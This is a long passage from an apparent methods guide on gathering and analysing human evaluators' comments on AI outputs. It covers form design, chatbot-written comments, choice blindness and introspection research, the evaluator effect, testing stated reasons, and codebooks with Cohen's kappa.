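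The percentages also no longer describe current AI agents. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the leaderboard figures for 10 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and did 41.3% of the projects at least as well as the freelancer. Such an agent presumably delivers far fewer broken files. Inconsistency may be more persistent, since the hardest projects, according to the report, are still those with many files that have to match, such as a 3D model of a house.

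Asking evaluators for an overall verdict and a reason works well when most outputs have an obvious flaw. As agents improve, evaluators will have to look harder and explain finer differences, and 11 minutes may no longer be enough. The researchers expected this and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

Developers can also combine a fixed list of reasons with free text, as METR did with its maintainers. The list makes the reasons easy to count, and the text supplies the details.

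### Marking the passage

Comments are easier to use when they point to a particular place in the output. The manager who copied out the sentence about Priya did this by hand. Some forms combine span annotation with free text, so evaluators can highlight words and attach a comment.

Asking for a passage may also make the ratings better. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked paid raters to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and support each rating with an excerpt from the page. After about 10,000 judgements, they concluded that the ratings had become more reliable and that experienced raters took no longer than before. Copying an excerpt is much quicker than writing an explanation, so this finding is consistent with the extra 16 minutes in Mertsiotaki and colleagues' study. Raters may need to search longer for an excerpt in a long AI output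 than in a web page.

Evaluators can't highlight something that is missing. This is a serious limitation because omissions were the leading complaint about answers to the pharmacists' training questions and affected over a third of the deliverables in the *Remote Labor Index*. A form that relies on highlighting should therefore have a separate place to report them.

Highlighting also works poorly for faults that involve several passages or files. If a house has a red roof in one picture and a grey roof in another, highlighting the red roof doesn't show that the fault is the mismatch. A sentence of explanation is more useful in such cases.

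### Before or after the rating

Most forms ask for a rating and then a reason, so evaluators tend to write comments that fit the rating they have already chosen. After choosing a 4, they may leave out a fault that would make the rating look too generous, or add a minor complaint to explain why they didn't give a 5. If they list the faults first, they have no rating to justify yet, but the list may then lower the rating. Someone who has just written down three small errors might give a 3 to an answer they would otherwise have given a 4.

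Neither OMNI nor the *Remote Labor Index* compared the two orders, so the choice depends on what the developers need most. If they want to find faults to fix, it makes sense to ask for comments first. If they want to compare new ratings with last year's, they should keep the order they used then. Changing the order won't show whether the reasons people give are the real ones.

Popp and colleagues found a related difference between remarks made during the task and afterwards. During the task, evaluators mostly talked about the quality of the text in front of them or asked what a criterion meant. In interviews at the end, they compared groups of similar texts and made broader observations. A developer therefore needs remarks made during the task to find a particular wrong sentence, but may learn more from the interviews when checking whether an assistant is generally too wordy.

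### Speaking instead of writing

The evaluators in that study preferred talking to typing, and Popp and colleagues concluded that conversations produced deeper insights. An interviewer can ask what someone means by "a bit off", which is hard to do with a form. The researchers recommend combining simple ratings with spoken feedback in supervised sessions.

Supervision also revealed misunderstandings. Many evaluators weren't sure whether to judge how faithfully an answer reproduced the source text or how well it answered the question. Nearly half had trouble with the criterion "honesty", which the researchers had defined by qualities such as correctness and completeness. Some evaluators thought it referred to emotion or the author's intentions. If they had been working alone at home, they might have commented on the machine's motives in a box meant for factual errors.

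Interviews are expensive, though, because somebody has to sit with each evaluator and the recordings have to be transcribed. An interviewer can also influence the answers, for instance by showing more interest in complaints than in praise. Popp and colleagues themselves consider supervision impractical for large studies. A team could still interview ten people first, use their answers to improve the form, and then send it to a thousand.

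### Required or optional, paid or unpaid

When comments are optional, the people who write them may differ from those who don't. In *A Comment on Employee Surveys*, Poncheri, Lindberg and colleagues (2008) report that dissatisfied employees were more likely to answer an open question, and that the comments tended to be negative. If users of AI systems behave the same way, optional comments will make a product look worse than most of its users think it is, and will include little from people who were satisfied with a wrong answer.

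Requiring a comment every time avoids this, but tired evaluators can just type "fine" or "see above". Even the clinicians who tested OMNI, who were experts with a personal interest in the project, wrote fewer than half as many comments as ratings, which is hardly surprising with ten ratings for each output. A minimum length doesn't help much, since people can pad "fine" to 30 words without adding any information.

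It is probably better to require fewer comments and ask more of each. A developer could pick one output in ten at random and require a careful comment on it, whatever its rating, while leaving comments optional for the rest. The random sample would include outputs rated 5 as well as those rated 1, so it could reveal false citations in an answer that a satisfied student had rated 4. Evaluators could still use the optional comments to report something urgent.

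Pay affects how much effort evaluators put into their comments. Someone paid a fixed amount per output earns less per hour by writing long comments. An hourly rate, such as the €12 that Popp and colleagues paid, removes that penalty. Unpaid users have no reason to rush or even to finish, so a form for them should be short.

Developers should match evaluators to the task. Cornelisse and colleagues gave the cancer letters to cancer specialists and the training questions to pharmacy academics. The evaluators' comments included points that few lay readers could have raised, such as conflicts with local clinical guidelines. However, all the evaluators had trained in Australia, and clinicians from elsewhere might have raised different objections.

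### Practice before the real work

Evaluators often practise on a few examples and discuss their answers before they start, which is known as calibration. For the *Remote Labor Index*, the evaluators watched videos and read documents on how to judge the work. One instruction was to tolerate minor flaws in the AI's version if the freelancer's had similar ones, because the client had accepted those. The researchers kept revising the instructions and checking the evaluators until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a sample of projects. The 94.4% agreement came from the final version of the instructions.

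The 94.4% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the AI work was unacceptable at the time. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When the evaluators compared two AI versions and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. The researchers' own checks are more convincing than the 94.4%. The researchers reviewed every case in which an evaluator had accepted the AI's work, and when two of them judged a random sample from 50 projects, they found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

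Thirteen of the 15 clinicians in the OMNI study said that a preparatory meeting with worked examples was helpful. But the study had no comparison group, so it did not measure the meeting's effect. Their answers also concern ratings more than comments. To improve comments, developers could show evaluators a vague comment and a specific one about the same output, like the two from the project manager. These examples should come from a different kind of task than the one being evaluated, or evaluators may look for the same fault.

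Evaluators also need to be able to find the instructions later. In Mertsiotaki and colleagues' first version, definitions appeared only if people held the mouse pointer over a small icon for a moment. Clicking the icon returned them to the top of the page. Many never saw a definition until a researcher showed them where to look. The redesign showed definitions when people clicked underlined blue words, but two of the five evaluators still had trouble finding them. It seems safer to print a short definition beside the box.

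### Comments written by chatbots

Reiter's worry that raters let a language model do their work applies especially to comments. Raters gain little from automating a score, which takes a second to pick, but a thoughtful paragraph takes minutes to write and a chatbot can produce one almost instantly. If they use one, the developers are paying for an LLM judge and treating its output as a person's opinion.

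Using a language model to write answers is common in similar work. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that around 30% of online workers used one to summarise texts when nobody told them not to. In a survey of people who take part in online research, 34% said they had used one to help answer open questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 2025). Neither figure covers comments on AI outputs. Some survey respondents will have been reluctant to admit using a language model, and the data on summaries are from 2023, when chatbots were less capable and fewer people used them, so the share could well be higher now.

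Zhang and colleagues also compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models, and found that the models' answers were more alike and more positive. Both tendencies are harmful in comments about faults, because a developer might read 200 paragraphs about "minor issues with clarity" and never find the one about Priya and the budget.

Comments written by a chatbot are difficult to detect. A form can record whether an evaluator typed or pasted a comment and how long it took, and 150 words pasted after ten seconds are a strong hint that a chatbot wrote them. But people can retype a chatbot's text, and honest evaluators sometimes draft their comments in another program. Many surveys include attention checks, questions designed to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online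 Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of them.

Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use language models and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. Together, these measures cut estimated use by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information, so honest work may look worse at first. Disabling copy and paste also makes it harder for evaluators to quote a faulty sentence, a problem that a highlighting tool would solve.

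Questions that depend on the evaluator's own knowledge are harder to hand over to a chatbot. It can find a contradiction between a summary and a transcript, but it can't know that the manager would have been embarrassed to send that summary to the team, though it could make up something plausible. Developers who rely on paid raters could watch a few of them write comments in supervised sessions, then compare those comments with the ones submitted online. If the online comments are longer, kinder and much more alike, a chatbot may have written many of them.

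## Whether evaluators' stated reasons can be trusted

Even a comment that a person wrote without a chatbot can contain two claims. The tenant's remark that 31 May was only seven weeks off is a claim about the letter. If she had added "so I took off a point", that would have been a claim about her own judgement. A developer can check the date with a calendar, but can't check whether it was the reason she took off a point. She could be right about the date and wrong about her reason, for example because she never gives anything a 5.

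When an evaluator says a date is wrong, the developer only needs to know that it is wrong to justify correcting it. To predict that correct dates will raise ratings, the developer also needs to know that wrong dates lowered them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people know their own reasons, with mixed results. Claims about outputs are easier to check than claims about reasons, although evaluators miss many faults and sometimes report faults that aren't there.

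### Plausible reasons that aren't the real ones

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't tell what has influenced their judgements. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position had an effect. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

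In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, memorising a relevant pair doubled the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. But the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, which may well be true but can't explain the doubling. Similarly, an evaluator might accurately praise an answer's clear headings but have chosen it for some other reason.

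People can also credit something that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read the full scene, and others read versions missing a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Of the students who read about the crib, 86% said this description had increased the scene's emotional impact, but students who read the scene without it reported practically the same impact.

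Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people work out what would plausibly have influenced them, much as an outsider would. People who had only read descriptions of some of the experiments made guesses similar to the participants' mistaken reports. An evaluator who blames a low rating on length may likewise be relying on the common belief that long answers are annoying.

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were often wrong too. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings experiment, argues that people who use the experiment to discredit introspection misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. The experiments establish that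 a sincere and plausible reason can be wrong, but they can't show how often evaluators' reasons are wrong.

### Defending a choice they never made

The stockings experiment showed that shoppers as a group had left an important influence out of the reasons they gave, but it didn't show which shoppers had been affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it.

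People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swapped photographs, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. People who missed the swap explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen. For example, one person praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

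The researchers called this effect choice blindness, and it isn't limited to faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and Tärning swapped the jams and teas people had chosen, and people noticed no more than a third of the time. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed at most half of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with answers written by AI. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After 10 of these choices, the worker saw the chosen answer again on a new page and was asked to justify it. In four of those 10 cases, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

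The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In 42 cases (21%), they justified their choice with details from the answer they had rejected. In 69 cases (34.5%), they described the answer they had chosen, apparently without realising that it wasn't the one on the screen. The other 71 justifications (35.5%) were too vague to match to either answer.

One worker praised "a clear list of steps" in an answer that had been swapped in for the one they chose. A developer who checked this comment against the answer on the screen would find it accurate, but the chosen answer had no such list, so the list can't have been the reason for the choice. Another swapped-in answer called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker called this "specific and accurate", which was wrong about the answer as well as the choice.

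The experiment is weaker evidence against evaluators' stated reasons than the 91% of unnoticed swaps suggests. The workers couldn't see the two answers side by side while they wrote, though many real forms allow this. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so many pairs were probably so close that the workers had little preference to remember. Wu also used language models to sort the justifications, and acknowledges that people should check more of that work. A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping both answers visible and labeled while evaluators explain their choice.

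Careful interviewing can help people remember a choice. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After some choices, an interviewer left the photograph face down and asked the student to go back over the moment of choosing, step by step. The interviewer asked how the student had compared the faces, but never why they had chosen one. Students later detected 80% of the swaps that followed such an interview, compared with 33% of the others.

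However, the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the questions contained no hints about the faces, but the interviewer's tone or body language could still have helped participants. Participants could also remember a face without knowing why they preferred it. The result supports Popp and colleagues' preference for spoken feedback, but an interview took 17 to 45 minutes, and few developers could spend that long on each judgement.

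LLM judges can have a similar problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of cases when its original reasoning was still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when it had initially given only its choice. It had probably been detecting the mistake by rereading its own explanation.

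### When giving reasons changes the judgement

In the experiments described so far, people explained a judgement they had already made. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, studied what happens when people give their reasons first. They had 49 students taste strawberry jams. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about something unrelated. All the students then rated the jams, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of trained experts.

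Students' preferences had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings if they hadn't analysed their reasons, but only 0.11 if they had (1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship). In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler concluded that looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong qualities. For example, a student might find it easy to write about chunkiness and then give it too much weight.

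The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* offers another explanation for the jam result. Most of the students who wrote reasons had to taste all five jams first, so they may have mixed up or forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version of the experiment, students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of these students. The article also points out that the students' written reasons closely matched their ratings, so these may have been the real reasons for their new ratings, even if writing them down had changed what the students thought.

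The jam result is another reason to have evaluators write comments and give ratings in the same order throughout a comparison. It may not apply when they are looking for factual errors, because a wrong date, unlike a taste for jam, is easy to describe, and describing it doesn't change whether it is wrong.

### Evidence that people know their reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran the strongest test in favour of stated reasons, with 1,144 participants across several experiments. In one, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had given to each respect. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they calculated from each person's choices.

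The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80, and 0.86 in a repeat with different pairs of homes. For choices between films it was 0.57. All three figures were higher than the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted for the homes. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study someone else's choices and work out the weights. These observers did noticeably worse than the people who had made the choices, so the choosers were probably not just guessing as an outsider would.

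Morris and colleagues made accurate reporting easier, though, by telling people in advance to pay attention to how they chose and later giving them a list of possible influences. A shopper who never thinks of position has no such help. Evaluators who use a rubric are more like the people choosing homes, so their reports of which criteria mattered most may be fairly accurate. Someone who explains a single rating in an empty box is closer to the shopper, particularly if the rating was influenced by something not listed on the form, such as tone or position.

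Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures the researchers tried, including reasoning tests and questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted it. A developer therefore can't identify trustworthy evaluators by asking people how well they know themselves.

### What evaluators miss

A separate question is whether evaluators notice the faults in an output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models from 2023 such as Llama 2 and Falcon. They asked online workers to mark whether each output contained various kinds of error, including factual errors and contradictions.

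To see whether a confident tone misled the workers, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Workers marked a smaller share of outputs as factually wrong than the researchers did. The gap was about 16 percentage points for outputs with ordinary wording, about 22 for assertive outputs and about 5 for cautious ones.

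Workers marked more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. However, the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. The models also refused requests much more often, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. The exact gaps may not apply to current models.

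*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models for or against an answer to a common-sense question changed how plausible people rated that answer. An AI system that explains its answers well may therefore receive fewer complaints about them, whether or not they are right.

Evaluators can also report faults that don't exist. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that the model had written for a different request. Workers correctly rated these below the matching outputs more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong or self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression and then assume that a bad answer has other faults.

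Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating, and they insisted that these had made them dislike him. Since only his manner differed between the films, the dislike must have come before the irritation. A developer should be especially careful with a long list of complaints about an output that has one glaring fault, because that fault may have prompted the other complaints.

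Few comments about factual errors may therefore mean that the system makes few errors, or that its confident tone keeps evaluators from noticing them. Ojewale and colleagues had the same problem, because the students who used ChatGPT had probably noticed only some of the errors in their conversations.

### Different evaluators find different problems

Two evaluators can study the same product and find different usability problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies of it in *The evaluator effect* (2001) and found it among both novice and experienced evaluators, for both serious and cosmetic problems. The average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

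Agreement here means the number of problems both evaluators found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. If they each report six problems and three are on both lists, they have found nine different problems, so their agreement is 3/9, or 33%.

Evaluators disagree even when they watch the same recordings. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse videos of four people using a product. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found in total, all four found only 20%, and 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list. They agreed more on severe problems, but all four still found only 41% of these, and 22% appeared on only one list.

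By these figures, each evaluator found roughly half of the 93 problems on average. Experienced professionals do not always find a higher share. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings of test sessions to experienced usability professionals. The nine who watched moderated sessions each reported, on average, only 33% of the problems that the nine found between them.

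The low figures partly depend on how researchers decide that two descriptions refer to the same problem. One evaluator may write "couldn't find the price" and another "menu is confusing" after watching the same user get lost. According to MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one of the studies it compared explained how the researchers had made these matches. Working conditions matter as well. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives an average agreement of about 17% when evaluators are free to use different methods, tasks and users. (Agreement between people who code the same comments is a different matter, since they don't have to find the problems first.)

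These studies concern software and websites, so the percentages may differ for AI outputs. An evaluator who reads a short letter has less to overlook than one who watches an hour of video. Still, a company that hires one expert to review its assistant should expect the expert to miss problems that a second would report. A fault that only one evaluator reports could be a false alarm or a real fault that the others missed, so it would be a mistake to discard comments just because nobody else made them.

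### Checking a comment

The easiest check is to compare the comment with the output and the request. A developer can run a program that the evaluator called faulty, or look up a reference that the evaluator said was invented. If the evaluator judged two answers, the developer should look at both, since the comment may describe either. This check shows whether the fault exists, but not whether it affected the rating.

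A second evaluator can help when the fault is a matter of judgement, such as a patronising tone. They should first review the output without seeing the original comment, to show whether they notice the fault unprompted. The developer can then show them the comment and ask whether it is correct. Agreement then is weaker evidence, because a well-argued comment may persuade them. Two evaluators can also make the same mistake, particularly if the output sounds confident, so factual claims still need checking against a reliable source.

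A developer can estimate how many errors evaluators miss by planting some. Suppose a developer changes a date in 20 meeting summaries and mixes them with unaltered ones. If the evaluators report 12 of the 20 wrong dates, they have missed 40%, and the developer shouldn't assume that dates are correct because no one commented on them. Planting half of the errors in assertive text and half in cautious text would also show whether tone affects detection. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, or the test may only show that people can spot absurd mistakes. The developer must also exclude the altered summaries from the system's score.

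None of these checks can establish why evaluators disliked an output. To find out, a developer has to change only the feature the evaluators blame and see whether their judgements change. Nisbett and Wilson did this when they removed the passage about the crib. This test takes more work than the others, but it makes sense before an expensive change whose main purpose is to please users. Developers should correct a wrong date or a dangerous dose whatever the effect on ratings, so those errors don't need the test.

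### Testing whether length is the problem

Suppose a railway company's AI assistant answers questions about refunds, and many evaluators give it low ratings with the comment "too long". The answers are long, averaging 300 words, but they also usually explain the rules first and only say in the last paragraph whether the passenger will get any money. Perhaps the evaluators dislike having to search for the answer, and blame the length.

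The developer takes 40 of these answers and prepares four versions of each: the original, one cut to 150 words, one with the decision moved to the top, and one with both changes. A colleague who doesn't know the purpose of the test checks that all four versions contain the same decision, conditions and deadlines, in the same tone. Without that check, the shorter versions might do better because they contain fewer mistakes, or worse because they leave out something useful.

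New evaluators then rate the answers from 1 to 5, without being told what differs. Ten people rate each version of each answer, which gives 400 ratings per version, and nobody sees two versions of the same answer. The average ratings might be:

| | Decision at the end | Decision at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 150 words | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Shortening the answers raises the average rating by 0.1 wherever the decision appears, while moving the decision to the top raises it by 0.8 at either length. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point around their average, the standard error of the difference between two versions is √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.07. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because ratings of the same answer tend to be similar. The 0.1 difference could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 0.8 difference almost certainly isn't.

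The evaluators were right that the answers were long, but length explains little or none of their low ratings. Long answers that started with the decision scored 3.9, while short answers that ended with it scored 3.2. The opposite result would have supported the evaluators' stated reason. A few evaluators may still have minded the length, since the test can't show what any one person was thinking. Based on these results, the company should move the decision to the top before spending money on making the answers shorter.

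The developer should also read the comments on the new versions. If evaluators write "too long" much less often once the decision is at the top, even though the answers are still 300 words, many of the earlier complaints were probably about having to read too far to find out about the refund.

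## Sorting comments into kinds of failure by hand

After analysts code the comments and group the codes into failure categories, they write rules for telling the categories apart. A second person often applies the rules independently to check how much the result depends on who sorts the comments.

Suppose a hospital is testing an AI tool that uses the recording of an appointment to draft a letter to the patient's family doctor. The patient gets a copy. Hospital doctors read the drafts for their own appointments and write comments, and an analyst sorts ten of them like this:

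| | Comment | Code | Failure category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Says metformin once a day. It's twice." | wrong dose | False statement |
| 2 | "We spent five minutes on her penicillin allergy and it isn't in there." | allergy missing | Missing information |
| 3 | "Nothing about the blood test the family doctor has to arrange." | blood test easy to overlook | Hard to find |
| 4 | "He doesn't have asthma. His brother does." | relative's illness given to patient | False statement |
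| 5 | "I would never tell a patient she 'failed' treatment." | wording blames patient | Unsuitable for patients |
| 6 | "Left knee at the top, right knee in the plan. It's the left." | wrong side of body | False statement |
| 7 | "The plan is at the bottom of page two. Nobody will get that far." | plan comes last | Hard to find |
| 8 | "Lists ramipril as a current medicine. I stopped it today, and the letter doesn't say so." | stopped medicine listed as current; change of medicine missing | False statement; Missing information |
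| 9 | "'Bilateral', 'idiopathic', 'sequelae'. My patients will give up." | unexplained medical terms | Unsuitable for patients |
| 10 | "The recording cuts out after ten minutes, so I can't tell if the follow-up date is right." | recording incomplete | None |

### Writing the codes

The analyst reads each comment beside the letter it describes, which changes the code for comment 3. The letter does mention the blood test, but in the middle of a long paragraph on the second page, and the doctor overlooked it. An analyst who read only the comment would have written "blood test missing", and the developers might have spent a week investigating why the tool drops blood tests. The complaint is still useful because a busy family doctor could easily overlook the same sentence.

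Codes should stay close to what the evaluator reported. "Wrong dose" is better than "inaccuracy" because the analyst can merge narrow codes later, but can split a broad one only by rereading all its comments. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' advice about causes applies here too, so the analyst coding comment 4 shouldn't guess whether the tool misheard the doctor or confused the two brothers.

### Grouping the codes

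The next step, axial coding, is to group similar codes into failure categories. AI developers mostly use the term for just this grouping. In the original method, developed by the sociologists Anselm Strauss and Juliet Corbin, the researcher also asks what conditions lead to an event, how people respond and what follows.

The same codes can form different groups. The analyst could have sorted the comments by subject, with comments 1 and 8 under "medicines", which would suit a hospital that wants its pharmacists to review part of each letter. For the tool's developers, it is more useful to group faults that they can find with the same check. They can find false statements by checking each sentence of the letter against the recording, and missing information by checking whether each important point in the recording appears in the letter. The first check alone would not reveal that the letter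 omits the penicillin allergy.

Comment 8 belongs in two categories. If the analyst had to choose one and picked "False statement", the developers might simply remove ramipril from the list of medicines. The family doctor would still not know that the hospital had stopped it, and might keep prescribing it.

Comment 10 fits none of the four categories, since it is about a problem with the recording. It is better to keep a list of such comments and reread it from time to time than to stretch a category to include them or put them under "other" and forget them. If several more doctors report incomplete recordings, the analyst should add a category for that problem.

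Ten comments are too few to settle the categories. The analyst keeps reading until new comments stop adding categories, a point known as saturation.

### Writing the codebook

So far the rules exist only in the analyst's head. The codebook puts them on paper so that someone else can apply them, and so that the analyst still applies them the same way next month. An entry might read:

| Part of the entry | "Missing information" |
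|---|---|
| Definition | The letter omits something from the appointment that the family doctor needs for the patient's care. |
| Use it for | Missing allergies, test results, changes of medicine and tasks for the family doctor |
| Don't use it for | Information that is in the letter but easy to overlook. Use "Hard to find". |
| Borderline case | If the letter gives outdated information in place of the missing fact, use "False statement" as well. |
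| Example | "We spent five minutes on her penicillin allergy and it isn't in there." |

The exclusion rule is probably the most useful part of a codebook entry, because coders rarely disagree about typical cases. For *Perceptions and Awareness of Healthcare Professionals Regarding FAIR Data Principles*, a study of health data sharing in Saudi Arabia, the lead researcher created 47 codes from discussions among professionals. Each code had a definition of 50 to 75 words, rules for what to include and exclude, and sample quotations. Two researchers then used the codebook to code a fifth of the text separately.

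### Measuring agreement

Two analysts, Leila and Sam, now use the hospital's codebook to code 100 new comments without seeing each other's work. Because a comment can belong to several categories, they compare their decisions one category at a time. For "Missing information", the result is:

| | Sam applies the label | Sam doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leila applies the label | 20 | 10 |
| Leila doesn't | 5 | 65 |

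They agree on 85 of the 100 comments but, as with the verdicts in the *Remote Labor Index*, much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of comments on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the label as often as they really did. Leila applied it to 30% of the comments and Sam to 25%. By chance, both would apply it to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of comments, and neither would apply it to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Together that makes 60%, so:

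κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

Leila and Sam agreed 85% of the time, compared with the 60% expected by chance. They therefore achieved 25 of the 40 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance.

Researchers disagree about whether 0.625 is good. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, point out that Landis and Koch themselves called their scale "clearly arbitrary", though some 46,000 publications have cited it. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, an article on laboratory tests, favors McHugh's stricter scale, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure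 called alpha, normally requires at least 0.800, and at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Leila and Sam's alpha would be about 0.63, which is below both thresholds.

The table is more informative than any of these adjectives. At least one coder applied the label to 35 comments, but both applied it to only 20 of those. If the hospital asked how many comments reported missing information, Leila would answer 30 and Sam 25.

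Kappa can also look alarmingly low when a category is rare. In *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, two researchers agreed on 97.85% of their coding but had a kappa of only 0.41. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a more extreme case, in which eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item but had a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.027. When nearly every answer is the same, chance alone would produce nearly complete agreement, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. For a fault that appears in three comments out of 100, Leila and Sam would learn more by reading those three comments than by calculating kappa.

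### What to do when agreement is low

When kappa is low, the coders should reread the comments they disagreed on, in this case 15. Suppose that in eight of Leila's ten extra comments, doctors complained that the letter didn't explain why they had chosen a treatment. Leila thought the family doctor needed the explanation, and Sam didn't. The codebook's phrase "needs for the patient's care" allows both readings, so neither coder made a mistake. Leila and Sam ask two family doctors, who say they need the explanation only when a treatment is unusual. The coders then add that rule to the codebook.

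Three of Sam's five extra comments concerned facts that were in the letter but hard to find. The codebook already covers this, so Sam only has to correct the labels. Another comment, "Medicines section is no good", is too vague for any rule to classify. The coders could ask the doctor what was wrong or mark the comment as unclear.

Sometimes coders keep confusing two categories however carefully they define them. Merging the two is reasonable if both kinds of fault need the same repair. Merging "Missing information" with "Hard to find" would also raise agreement, but then the developers couldn't tell whether to add facts to the letters or move existing ones to the top.

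After changing a rule, the coders have to recode every comment that the change might affect, including the ones they had agreed on. They should then measure agreement on new comments, since agreement on the 15 they have just discussed would prove very little. Suppose they code another 100 comments. Both coders apply the label to 24, neither applies it to 70, and each applies it to three that the other does not. Kappa is now about 0.85.

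Even then, they may both be wrong. Two analysts without medical training could agree perfectly that a missing kidney result doesn't matter.

### Where the method comes from

Open coding comes from grounded theory, an approach the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed in the 1960s, in which researchers build theories from their observations instead of starting with a theory and testing it. In content analysis, a separate tradition, trained readers sort texts into defined categories and count how many fall into each. Thematic analysis is a broader term for finding patterns of meaning in texts such as interviews. The hospital analyst borrows from all three, making up codes as a grounded theorist would and later counting the categories as in content analysis.

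Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models*, used thematic analysis after collecting scores. Sixteen nurses and doctors rated advice from three models on 30 hospital infection problems, using five scales such as usefulness and quality of evidence. The ratings were generally positive. They were also so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 79.6% of their variation, which means the five scales measured little more than one overall impression. The researchers then reviewed the advice itself for errors in clinical judgement, factual accuracy and practicality. They found, for example, that DeepSeek V3 recommended treating a patient for tuberculosis because of one positive smear test, without considering related bacteria that can also cause a positive result.

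### The dispute over agreement figures

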